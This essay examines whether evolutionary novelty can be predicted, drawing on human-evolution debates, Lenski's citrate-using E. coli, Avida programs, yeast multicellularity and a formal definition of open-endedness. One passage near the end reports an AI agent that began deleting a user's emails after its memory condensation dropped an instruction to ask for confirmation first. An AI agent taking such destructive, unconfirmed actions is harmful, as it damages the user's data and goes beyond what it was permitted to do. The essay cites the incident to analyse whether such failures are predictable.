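A rise in the number of steps needed to make tools was a real warning sign, but it was not limited to the ancestors of living people. Neanderthal tools took nine to 13 steps to make, and some Neanderthal spear points were more complex than the blades our own species was making at about the same time. An observer who took complex tools as a sign of future cities would have wrongly predicted that Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, would build them.

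### Did modern behaviour begin suddenly?

Archaeologists also disagree about whether there was a later break, when people with modern bodies began to behave in modern ways. The usual signs of modern behaviour include art, ornaments, bone tools, fishing and long-distance trade. Klein argued in 2000 that the full set appeared only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. He thought that people before then had made much the same tools for long periods, hunted less effectively and left no indisputable art.

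Klein's explanation is a genetic mutation that reorganised the brain and may have made modern spoken language possible. In Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002), he conceded that nobody could yet test this directly. Klein (1995) had already pointed out that the proposed change was in the brain's organisation rather than its size, and that fossil skulls preserve little evidence of organisation. An observer who measured heads would therefore have missed the change. Klein also said that many artifacts of a modern kind from Africa, indisputably much more than 45,000 years old, would count against his explanation.

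McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that such evidence already existed. They found most of the supposed signs of the revolution in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time. On this view, people assembled modern behaviour gradually in Africa and later took it elsewhere, and the revolution looked sudden because archaeologists knew Europe's record much better. Klein replied that a few early masterpieces might be the work of "an occasional premodern Leonardo", and that some of the best examples might have slipped down from younger layers.

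Later finds have made that reply harder to defend. *Techno-Cultural Characterization of the MIS 5* reports engraved ochre, shell beads and bone tools from layers about 78,000 to 71,000 years old at Blombos Cave in South Africa. In 2026 the Syrian news agency SANA reported on Jojosi, also in South Africa, where people quarried stone for tools between about 220,000 and 110,000 years ago. They left hundreds of thousands of stone pieces per cubic metre but no sign of long stays, which suggests that they planned trips there just to quarry. Of Colagè and d'Errico's 103 innovations, 76 were established more than 50,000 years ago, including 25 between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago.

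This largely meets Klein's condition, though his date still matters somewhat because every kind of art on the list that depicts something, such as an animal, dates from 45,000 years ago or later. Colagè and d'Errico found no abrupt change in how people passed on knowledge, and they consider this gradual pattern incompatible with a single biological change behind modern thought.

Gradual change can be uneven. In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African evidence by region and found that innovations appeared at different times in different places, lasted for different periods, and often led to nothing more. They found neither a threshold nor a continent-wide build-up. Southern Africa's Still Bay industry, known for its finely worked stone points, lasted from about 77,000 to 70,000 years ago. Someone who visited during that period could have mistaken a local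 episode for the start of a general advance.

The disagreement matters for prediction because a sudden mutation would have given no archaeological warning, while a patchy build-up would have given many warnings, most of them false. Recent evidence favours a patchy build-up, so an observer would have needed a theory of what allowed some innovations to last. Researchers have proposed several.

### A larger primate brain

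The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count brain cells by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei. A researcher counts the nuclei in small samples and uses those counts to estimate the total for the whole brain. In *The human brain in numbers* (2009), she reported that a human brain has on average about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer.

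The count is close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. The number of neurons in primate brains increases roughly in proportion to brain mass, whereas rodent neurons get larger as brains grow, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms. On this account, humans have an ordinary primate brain that became unusually large. Applying the primate rule to the volumes in the first table gives about 29 billion neurons for the makers of the earliest flaked tools, 51 billion for the first makers of handaxes and 76 billion for the makers of Levallois tools.

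Key describes a feedback that could have driven this growth. Stone tools let hominins cut up meat and other rich foods, which require less chewing and digestion. The energy saved could support a larger brain, and hominins with larger brains could find better ways to get food.

Brain growth was the clearest early sign, because an observer could have measured it over millions of years, but it was a poor guide to timing. Brain volume roughly doubled before tools rose well above Paige and Perreault's baseline, and it reached its present size at least 130,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed. Neuron counts are also an imperfect guide to ability. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, though nearly all are in its cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Counting only neurons in the cortex resolves the elephant's case, but Mortensen and colleagues, using a different counting method,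 estimated in 2014 that a long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons there. The observer would therefore have needed the number of neurons in the cortex and some independent knowledge of what a given number makes possible.

### Language

Language would let a toolmaker explain what a learner cannot see, such as why a stone needs preparing before the decisive blow. Key cites experiments by Morgan and colleagues in which people passed on toolmaking more successfully when they could teach, especially with words. He also reviews work by Stout and colleagues, who found that making late Acheulean tools requires more complex sequences of action than striking simple flakes. Brain scans show that making Acheulean tools activates regions closely linked to language. This fits the idea that toolmaking and language evolved together, although the overlap does not prove that either caused the other.

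Apes may have some of the abilities that such sequences require. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) compared chimpanzees using hammer-like tools with people making Oldowan and Acheulean stone tools. The chimpanzees' sequences typically had fewer levels of nested steps, and the Acheulean sequences had the most. But Oldowan sequences involved more separate rules than Acheulean ones, so the ranking depends partly on the measure.

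Conversation leaves no physical trace, so Colagè and d'Errico estimated what each innovation would have required of a teacher. They scored 19 ways of passing on knowledge from 0 to 4 for every innovation, giving the top score in each category of teacher's behaviour to the simplest method that would be enough. They then changed 12% of the scores after specialists gave their own judgements. In their estimates, explanation alongside a demonstration began to replace demonstration alone as the main method between 400,000 and 300,000 years ago. Explanation without any demonstration became noticeable only after about 75,000 years ago. Colagè and d'Errico think the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. Their sequence is plausible, but it depends on modern experts' ideas of what is hard to learn.

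An observer on the spot could have recorded how people taught and checked whether learners understood instructions about things that were out of sight. This would have been more direct and much better evidence than a brain scan or a collection of handaxes.

### Learning from others

A creature that copies well can start from what earlier generations worked out. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether young children have a general advantage over apes or a particular advantage in learning from others. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were too young to have had much schooling.

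Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a useful tool. The children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68% on these, and the orangutans 59%. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze or work out what someone was trying to do. The children averaged 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%.

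If early hominins differed from apes in the same way, an observer who tested how well each individual solved physical problems could have found no difference, but social tests would have shown a large one. Critics, including the primatologist Frans de Waal, objected that the comparison was unfair because the experimenters were human, so the children dealt with their own species while the apes dealt with another. This could exaggerate the social gap, but it is a weaker explanation for why the apes did so well on the physical tasks, which human experimenters also ran.

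More recent work has narrowed the supposed gap in copying. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups a puzzle box that required several actions in the right order. None solved it in three months, though they had everything they needed. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. Chimpanzees can therefore acquire a skill from others that they had failed to invent.

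This is one requirement for cumulative culture, but not the whole process. Humans supplied the original solution, and the experiment did not require any chimpanzee to improve on it. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, a 2025 review, notes that wild chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years. The review finds tentative evidence of accumulation in other animals. Bighorn sheep that people had moved to new areas did not migrate at first, but over generations they extended their routes and became better at reaching fresh grass.

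*Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* (2025) describes humans as differing from other primates mainly in mechanism and scale, meaning how exactly they copy, and how often and how quickly they invent things and spread them. If so, an observer who asked whether a species has culture would have got the same answer for both lineages. It would have been more useful to measure how much of a skill survives each time one individual learns it from another, and how often someone improves it.

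### Numbers of people

A larger population contains more potential inventors and is less likely to lose what they invent. Suppose each person who knows a skill has a 50% chance of failing to pass it on, and the number who know it recovers in each generation as long as somebody succeeds. With five such people, the chance that all of them fail in one generation is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Over 100 generations, the skill has a 96% chance of disappearing. With ten people, that chance falls to 9%. A modest increase in population could therefore allow knowledge to start building up without any change in the brain.

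Experiments and observations of other animals give this some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that laboratory groups are more likely to build on earlier solutions when they are larger or partly connected. *The effect of habitat health and environmental change on cultural diversity* describes a similar pattern in Dupont's lark, whose songs became less diverse as its population fell.

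Critics doubt that this explains the human record. Klein pointed out that most African populations seem to have shrunk during a drought between about 60,000 and 30,000 years ago, the period in which he placed the great change. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* disputes earlier mathematical models that linked growing complexity to growing populations. It instead defines complexity by how much the parts of a technique depend on one another, and finds that population size then has a much weaker effect.

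Scerri and Will give a central role to population, which includes how groups were divided and connected as well as how many people there were. To predict a change, an observer would have had to map who learned from whom across a continent, and counting the people at one camp would have helped little. The tools at that camp could also have been misleading. *Continuity of the Middle Stone Age into the Holocene* reports that when the last ice age ended, some African groups were still making tools in a tradition about 300,000 years old, while neighbouring groups used radically different tools. An observer who saw only the groups using the old tradition 11,000 years ago could have concluded that they would never change, just as people elsewhere were beginning to farm.

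## Does evolution produce the same abilities when it is run again?

Human evolution happened only once, so its record can't show whether cities were a likely outcome or a lucky one. Biologists can investigate such questions by looking for abilities that evolved independently in separate lineages, or by starting several populations from the same ancestor, keeping them under the same conditions and seeing how similar they become.

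In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the seas of about 500 million years ago and letting it run again. Gould believed, from fossils in the Burgess Shale in Canada, that animals then had a far greater range of body plans than animals do now. He thought that if different ones had survived, life today would be radically different. In Gould's view, as Blount (2011) explains in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, natural selection keeps evolution within broad limits, but chance events decide much of what happens within them, and each event affects everything that follows.

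Simon Conway Morris, who had helped reinterpret the same fossils, came to the opposite view. Blount quotes his summary that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions to similar problems. One example he discusses in *Evolution* is the flagellum, a rotating tail that many microbes use to swim. Its motor evolved independently in bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms.

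Convergent evolution shows that some abilities evolve more than once, but a list of examples can't show how common this is. To estimate that, we would also have to count the abilities that evolved only once and those that could have evolved but never did.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that people use it both for an unlikely event that nobody could have predicted and for an event that depends on an earlier one. The second kind of event may be quite likely once the earlier one has happened. Dependence is also easier to test than unpredictability, because a researcher can restart evolution from before and after the earlier event and compare the results.

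### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, in flasks of sugary liquid. Every day, his group moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold by doubling for about 6.64 generations. Every 500 generations, or about 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample that they can revive later.

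The sugar is glucose, and there is little of it. The liquid also contains about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, added to bind metals rather than as food. *E. coli* can feed on citrate only without oxygen, and the flasks are well supplied with air. Microbiologists use this inability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen to help identify the species. None of the populations could use the citrate as food during their first 30,000 generations.

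By generation 31,500, one population contained cells that could use citrate, but only very weakly. Soon after generation 33,000, cells that used it much better became the majority, and the number of bacteria in the flask rose several-fold.

National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* explains that the long wait was puzzling because each population had gone through billions of mutations, probably enough for every typical genetic change to have occurred several times. Either citrate use needed an extraordinarily rare mutation, or it needed a more ordinary one that had no useful effect until other mutations had occurred.

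Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, used the frozen samples to test whether the mutation was simply rare, in which case bacteria from any generation should be equally likely to produce it, or depended on earlier mutations, in which case later bacteria should be more likely to produce it. They revived bacteria from twelve points in the population's history and let them evolve again in three separate experiments. According to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, they tested about 40 trillion cells.

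No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones (each grown from a single cell) of the first 15,000 generations. Across all the experiments, 13 of the 270 clones produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later.

The zero for the ancestor puts a limit on how often it could have mutated into a citrate user. If the rate were high enough to give three mutants on average in 8.4 trillion cells, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. The rate is therefore probably below

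3 ÷ 8.4 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation.

History clearly mattered, but it did not make citrate use inevitable. Even among the later clones, most produced no citrate users.

### How the ability developed

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced the genomes of 29 clones from this population and divided the change into three stages. In potentiation, mutations accumulate that bring an ability within reach. In actualisation, a mutation first produces the ability, perhaps very weakly. In refinement, later mutations make it effective.

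Actualisation was the easiest to trace. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally off when oxygen is present. In one cell, a copying error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 letters of DNA. This put a copy of *citT* next to a promoter, a genetic switch, that is on when oxygen is present. When the researchers inserted the new arrangement into a cell with the right earlier mutations, its descendants could grow on citrate. But they took more than 60 hours to start growing on it after the glucose ran out, and in the main experiment the researchers would have moved them to fresh glucose long before that. The new ability gave them an advantage of only about 1%.

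The bacteria became better at using citrate partly because they gained more copies of the duplicated stretch. Early citrate users had two to nine copies, and the extra copies put *citT* next to the active promoter in more places. When the researchers added many copies of the new arrangement at once to a cell from the same lineage, the cell grew about as well on citrate as bacteria from generation 33,000.

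They then put the same genetic material into the original ancestor and into two other lineages from the flask. These bacteria grew slowly and erratically on citrate, which shows that earlier mutations in the successful lineage had helped it grow on citrate. The replays also support this, since eight of the 37 clones from the successful lineage produced citrate users, compared with four of 152 from the other two. Blount and colleagues infer at least two potentiating mutations, one from before the three lineages separated and a later one in the successful lineage.

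The ability recurred more reliably than the mutation behind it. The researchers examined 19 citrate users from the replays, and all had mutations affecting *citT*. Some had duplicated the gene, though no two duplications had the same boundaries. In others, a mobile piece of DNA had inserted next to it, and in one a long stretch of DNA had flipped over.

An observer at generation 20,000 would have had almost no chance of noticing potentiation, because the potentiating mutations had no known effect that a simple test could detect. Replays could have given about 11,000 generations' warning (four and a half years), but only if the observer had grown trillions of cells and thought to test them on citrate.

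### Forty-six citrate users in a hurry

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich argued in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016) that citrate use was rare only because of how Lenski ran his experiment. They noted that Barry Hall had obtained citrate-using *E. coli* by accident in 1982, while trying to evolve bacteria that could eat a different chemical. After 14 days, he found his bacteria growing on the citrate in the liquid.

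Van Hofwegen's group gave bacteria citrate, either alone or with a small amount of another food, and left most cultures for a week between transfers. They obtained 46 independent citrate users. The first necessary mutations took as few as 12 generations, and refinement took no more than 100. Some citrate users came from Lenski's ancestral strain and appeared after 63 days in liquid equivalent to his. That is nine weekly transfers of about six generations each, or roughly 54 generations, compared with 31,000 in Lenski's experiment. The mutations were of the same kind as those in Lenski's flask. A strain without *citT* produced no citrate users.

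The time between transfers, a day in Lenski's experiment and a week in the other cultures, explains much of this. Lenski's flasks got fresh glucose every day, so cells that could not use citrate kept growing, and a mutant that needed 60 hours to start growing on citrate never had enough time. In a weekly culture, the glucose was gone for days, so even a weak citrate user could multiply while its rivals starved.

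Later work on Lenski's flask partly answers the challenge. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that two mutations, the *citT* duplication and one that switches on another transporter gene, are enough for full use of citrate, which fits Van Hofwegen's results. But the bacteria in the flask apparently could not evolve citrate use this way until earlier mutations had made it possible.

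*Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* gives an explanation based on two earlier changes. Some of the bacteria had adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of other cells, which changed their metabolism so that taking in citrate became slightly useful instead of harmful. Mutations with large benefits had also become rarer, so weak citrate users were less likely to lose out to a rival with a big new advantage. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, likewise conclude that the lineage had to keep its potential to adapt until competition eased. On this account, the first weak citrate users needed a long evolutionary history to survive in those particular flasks, though *E. coli* did not need one to be able to use citrate.

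Van Hofwegen and colleagues were right that the ability to use citrate was only a few mutations away. They went too far in claiming that Lenski's experiments refuted contingency, because conditions were the same in all twelve flasks and so can't explain why only one population evolved the ability. Luck alone could explain that, but the replays show that history also played a part. Minnich and Hovde, two of the challengers, clarify in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that their remark about contingency referred to an early interpretation of Lenski's. They also acknowledge that no other flask has produced citrate users in the 20 years since.

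In 1988, an observer who had read Hall's work could have predicted that citrate use was possible, and could have produced it within weeks by changing the conditions. But the observer could not have used either Hall's work or that experiment to predict which flask would evolve citrate use, or that it would take 31,000 generations.

### A curve that worked

Fitness in the same experiment was much easier to forecast. The researchers measure it by growing evolved bacteria and their ancestors together in a flask and comparing how fast they multiply. A fitness of 1.5 means that the evolved bacteria double one and a half times for each doubling of the ancestors.

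In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for how fitness had changed over 50,000 generations. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* describes the comparison. In both curves, fitness rises quickly at first and then more slowly. One, a hyperbola, approaches a ceiling:

fitness = 1 + *at* / (*t* + *b*),

where *t* is the number of generations. The other, a power law, slows down without ever reaching a limit:

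fitness = (1 + *ct*)^*d*.

In each case, the researchers choose the constants that fit the measurements best.

The power law and the hyperbola can look almost identical for a long time. With the illustrative values *c* = 0.005 and *d* = 0.1, the power law gives 1.48 at generation 10,000. A hyperbola chosen to match it at generations 5,000 and 20,000 gives 1.50, too close for most measurements to tell apart. By generation 50,000, the power law gives 1.74, while the hyperbola gives 1.65 and can never rise above 1.71.

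Both curves fitted the data well, but the power law fitted much better. When Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations and used them to predict the rest, the hyperbola predicted too little improvement, while the power law came close. *Sustained fitness gains* then added more than 1,100 competitions and 10,000 generations, and the power law again did better. It would have been wrong to conclude from the slowing progress that fitness must be approaching a ceiling.

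At generation 20,000, an observer could have predicted average fitness at generation 50,000 quite accurately without foreseeing that one population would evolve the ability to eat citrate. But the number of bacteria in that population's flask jumped several-fold, and extrapolating from the first 30,000 generations would not have predicted the jump.

A curve that fits well may also be little help in identifying what causes the improvement. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) tested several explanations for the slowdown, including ones in which the benefit of one mutation does not depend directly on others. The shape of the fitness curve alone did little to distinguish them. Wiser (2015) found the same kind of power law in populations of computer programs, which share no chemistry with bacteria. This is encouraging for forecasting aggregates, but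 it suggests that an aggregate contains little information about the system that produced it.

### Programs that evolve

The programs ran in Avida, a software world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues had used Avida in 2003 to study how a complicated ability evolves (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*). Because the computer keeps a full record, they could trace every mutation between an ancestor and its descendants.

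Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could only copy themselves. Programs earned extra processing time, which let them copy themselves faster, if they performed any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The simplest operations doubled the rate at which a program earned processing time, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and gives a one wherever they match and a zero wherever they differ. A program can perform EQU using only one type of basic logic instruction, but it has to use that instruction at least five times and move the intermediate results around correctly.

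The researchers ran the experiment with different rewards:

| Which operations earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

Removing one or two of the simpler rewards made little difference. For each of the 36 ways of doing this, EQU evolved in at least one of the ten populations tested. Removing all the simpler rewards seems to have prevented EQU from evolving. It appeared in none of those 50 populations, even though they produced more distinct programs on average, about 21 million compared with 12 million, because their programs tended to be shorter and multiply faster. The true chance of EQU evolving without the simpler rewards could still be as high as about 6%, but it is clearly far below 46%.

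Evolution built EQU partly from instructions that programs already used for simpler operations. In one closely studied population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, 35 of which were essential to it. Of those 35, 22 were also essential to simpler operations. Yet EQU appeared after a change to only one instruction. A test for EQU would have scored zero until then, while the number of simpler operations a program could perform would have been a useful precursor. The immediate parents of the first EQU programs could perform between four and eight of these simpler operations.

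The routes to EQU took between 51 and 721 mutational steps, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle. In the closely studied population, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed one of the simpler abilities and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried it, and an observer would have expected their line to die out. But the next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful one, EQU disappeared.

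Some readers may object that rewarding steps on the way to EQU biased the experiment toward producing it. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, so this was what they had to test. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of evolution, but a more serious limitation for prediction is that they had listed all nine operations beforehand. An observer who knew the rewards could have estimated the chance of EQU from a few dozen runs, but the study doesn't show whether anyone could predict an ability that wasn't on the list.

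### From single cells to clusters

Some changes that look momentous happen nearly every time evolution is run again. The origin of multicellular life is usually counted among the great evolutionary transitions, but yeast can take a first step towards it in a week.

Clusters of yeast cells sink faster than single cells, so researchers can select for clusters by growing yeast in a tube, letting it settle and keeping only what sinks to the bottom. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports an experiment in which researchers let ten populations of a dairy yeast settle for seven minutes each day and kept the bottom 6.7%. Clusters had evolved in all ten populations by the tenth round, after about 70 generations. Earlier experiments had given a similar result in baker's yeast, although the two species diverged about 100 million years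 ago.

*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that a single mutation disabling the gene *ACE2* makes baker's yeast grow in branching clusters, called snowflakes, because new cells stay attached to their mothers. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes other routes to clustering, including one that makes cells stick together and several that disable different genes for cell separation. Many mutations can therefore produce clusters, since a gene can be disabled in many ways and disabling any one of several genes is enough. Citrate use, by contrast, required a silent gene to be switched on in a cell that was ready for it.

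These experiments also select for clusters about as directly as possible. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* describes settling in a tube as a way to favour large size, not as an imitation of any particular natural environment. Citrate use also became common in Van Hofwegen's bacteria once the conditions strongly favoured it. An observer who knows what is being selected, and how many simple mutations would produce it, has good reason to expect a change to recur.

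It is easier to predict the direction of the change than how far it will go, and a cluster of identical cells is still a long way from an animal with organs. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that snowflake yeast became up to 20,000 times larger over 600 rounds in earlier work. It then compares them with floc yeast, whose cells clump together instead of staying attached after division. In a 24-week experiment with 40 populations, both kinds evolved to settle faster, but floc yeast became 12 times as fast and snowflake yeast only 1.3 times as fast, about a ninefold difference.

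### When does evolution repeat itself?

Few biologists now argue that evolution is entirely a matter of chance or entirely repeatable. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* (2026) says researchers have found plenty of evidence for both chance and repetition. It argues that the useful question is whether biologists can predict when evolution will repeat itself.

The answer depends partly on the level of detail. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, also from 2026, followed two kinds of yeast for 10,000 generations. Its review of earlier experiments describes gains in fitness as reproducible, but the exact mutations and their order as typically unpredictable. At an intermediate level of detail, separate populations often change the same genes or groups of genes. Some general features of populations also recur. Six of Lenski's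 twelve populations evolved unusually high mutation rates, and in nine of the twelve, separate lineages came to coexist.

Traits can also evolve in parallel without matching changes in DNA. *Repeatability of evolution and genomic predictions of temperature adaptation in seed beetles* (2025) compared beetle populations that had adapted to hot and cold conditions. It measured the similarity between two populations' genetic changes as an angle, where 0° means changes in the same direction and 90° means no similarity. Traits evolved more similarly in the heat than in the cold, but the genetic changes did not, with average angles of 85° in the heat and 83° in the cold. An observer could therefore have predicted the heated beetles' traits more confidently than the genes responsible for them.

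Whether evolution repeats itself also depends on the genetic differences present at the start. *Beyond Fixation* (2026) describes an experiment that took populations adapted to two different sets of conditions and swapped them. Populations that ended up under the same conditions became very similar across their genomes. The paper presents this as strong evidence against a dominant role for contingency. But these populations began with many genetic variants, and selection could act on the same ones each time. Lenski's bacteria started out genetically identical and depended on new mutations, so chance and the order of events could affect the outcome more. The result is good evidence about populations with plenty of existing variation, but much weaker evidence about abilities that require new mutations.

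An outcome can depend completely on an earlier event and still be predictable. The 2024 study of *E. coli* that distinguished the two meanings of contingency followed bacteria through long periods without food. It found that populations evolved in extremely similar ways, and that the value of many mutations depended on earlier ones. Both can be true if the earlier mutations themselves recur. Suppose one mutation arises in 95% of populations, and a second is useless without it but arises in 90% of the populations that have it. About 86% of populations will end up with both. If the first arises in only 10% of populations, that figure falls to 9%, even though the second still depends on the first in the same way.

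## Does open-endedness put a limit on prediction?

In the experiments on bacteria, yeast and Avida's programs, an observer could have named the new ability beforehand, even if it was hard to predict when or in which lineage it would appear. Some theorists think evolution as a whole is different. They believe an open-ended system keeps producing things that nobody could have listed in advance, so even the best observer must eventually fail to predict them. Testing this claim requires a more precise definition of open-endedness than the informal one in the first section.

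### A definition that includes the observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition of open-endedness that several later papers on AI have adopted or built on. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be organisms, research papers, strategies in a game or successive versions of an AI agent. X_T is the artifact that appears at time *T*. An observer uses a statistical model to predict artifacts, and X̂_t is that model after the observer has seen the first *t* of them. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how badly that model predicts artifact *T*. For example, ℓ(200, 950) is the loss on artifact 950 for an observer who stopped watching after artifact 200. E[ ] is the average over any randomness in the system.

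The system is novel to the observer if

for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

If an observer stops learning at time *t*, then for any later artifact there must be a still later one that the observer would predict even less well. Hughes and colleagues relate this to an idea from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised people would be by a future event if they still saw the world as they do today.

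The system is learnable if

for every *T* and all *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Here the artifact stays the same while the observer's experience grows from *t* to *t′*. More experience must always improve the prediction. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student reading another laboratory's papers. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones less surprising.

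### A machine that invents symbols

Imagine a machine that prints one symbol at each step, choosing at random from its stock, with equal chances for each. It starts with two symbols and invents another after every hundred steps. It therefore has three symbols during steps 101 to 200 and eleven during steps 901 to 1,000. The observer predicts that the symbol at any later step will be one it has already seen. The loss is 1 if this is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the average loss is the chance of being wrong:

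average loss = 1 − (symbols the observer has seen ÷ symbols the machine has).

After a hundred steps with the same stock, the observer has almost certainly seen every symbol in it. The table gives the average loss for three observers who stop learning at different times.

| Observer stops learning after | Symbols seen | Loss at step 250 | Loss at step 950 | Loss at step 9,950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
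| Step 200 | 3 | 25% | 73% | 97% |
| Step 500 | 6 | – | 45% | 94% |
| Step 900 | 10 | – | 9% | 90% |

The increase in loss along each row is novelty, and the decrease down each column is learnability. If the machine runs forever, it meets both conditions exactly.

An observer who keeps learning does much better, because the machine gets easier to predict one step ahead even as it gets harder to predict from a fixed date. At step 201, when the machine has just invented its fourth symbol, there is a 25% chance that the next symbol will be unfamiliar. At step 9,901, when it has just invented its 101st, the chance is 1%.

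Hughes and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with a television that shows random noise. Once the observer has learned how often each level of brightness occurs, there is nothing left to learn, and the average loss is the same for every later frame. If a dot has ten equally likely levels of brightness, its loss, −ln(*p*), is about 2.3 in the next frame and in one a million frames later. The television is very hard to predict, but it is not open-ended because it stops producing novelty. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it may go on surprising the observer, but it then fails the learnability condition because the old channels don't help predict the next one.

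### What the definition leaves open

The definition allows much more prediction than the word "open-ended" suggests. The loss has to keep rising for an observer who has stopped learning, but it can rise more and more slowly and stay below a fixed limit, as in the symbol machine, where it never reaches 100%.

An open-ended system can also produce later artifacts that are easy to predict. Suppose the machine went back to its first two symbols for a hundred steps in every thousand. An observer who stopped learning at step 200 could predict those stretches almost perfectly, however far ahead they were. The machine would still be open-ended, because its other stretches would keep getting harder to predict.

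The result also depends on what the observer wants to know. Someone who asks only how many symbols the machine has, and has noticed the hundred-step rule, can calculate that it will have 101 at step 9,950. For that observer, the machine has no novelty. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the loss without knowing anything about the system. This stops people from changing the loss afterwards to get the answer they want, but they can still start with a coarse question.

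Observers also differ in what they know and can learn. Suppose a Go program is still improving, and the loss measures only how often it wins against perfect play. Someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in the program. An average player might find its later moves too strange to learn from. The program could therefore be open-ended for a professional but not for the other two observers.

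A finite record can't prove or disprove that a system meets the novelty condition. Every record has a last artifact, and nobody can say whether one that was harder to predict would have followed. Even a system that has been repeating itself for years might still produce something new. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define a finite version, in which a system is open-ended up to some time horizon.

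### A circular argument

A system's open-endedness does not by itself show that it is unpredictable. Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, an open-ended system becomes less predictable to an observer who has stopped learning (the novelty condition), but an observer who keeps watching will predict it better. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt this definition in an argument about the safety of AI agents. They use the novelty condition to show that there will always be later artifacts to which the observer gives a lower probability, and conclude that open-ended AI systems are "intrinsically unpredictable". This conclusion only repeats the novelty condition and ignores the part of the definition about an observer who keeps watching.

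The argument doesn't show that any actual system is open-ended. Finding that out requires observing the system, and the answer will apply to a particular observer, loss and period. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that started deleting a user's emails. The agent had run short of working memory, and the mechanism for condensing its memory had discarded an instruction to ask for confirmation first. Someone who knew how the mechanism worked could have predicted this alarming failure, and a single failure of this kind isn't evidence of endless novelty.

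Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended AI systems are not yet in wide use. Their practical concern is still reasonable for any system that keeps changing, because a safety test run in January may not cover what the system does in June.

### New combinations and new concepts

Some novelties are easier to foresee than others. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor (2018) distinguishes three kinds, building on work by Banzhaf and colleagues. He assumes that an observer has a model of the system and a more general set of concepts for building such models.

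Exploratory novelty fits the existing model. Taylor's examples include a new vertebrate species with a different number of vertebrae. Expansive novelty requires a change to the model but no new concepts. In a simulation whose creatures have only moved like snakes, legs would be a new way of moving forward over land. Transformational novelty requires a new concept, as the first winged flight or the first visual system might have done.

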